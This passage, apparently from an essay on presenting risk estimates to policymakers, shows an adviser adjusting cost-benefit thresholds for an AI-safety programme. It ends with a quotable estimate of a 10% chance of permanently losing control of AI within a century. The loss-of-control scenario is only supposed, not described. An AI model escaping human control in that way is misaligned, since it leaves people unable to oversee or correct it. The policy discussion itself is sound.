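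The original also left out the assumption that the programme would prevent one catastrophe in ten. The adviser has no good evidence for this assumption, and if the programme would prevent only one in a hundred, the thresholds rise to 50% and 0.25%.

A minister might read the whole table, but a newspaper would not print it, so the adviser could tell a reporter, "This is only a guess, but I think there's a 10% chance we permanently lose control of AI within a century. I'd spend $200 billion to make that a tenth less likely."
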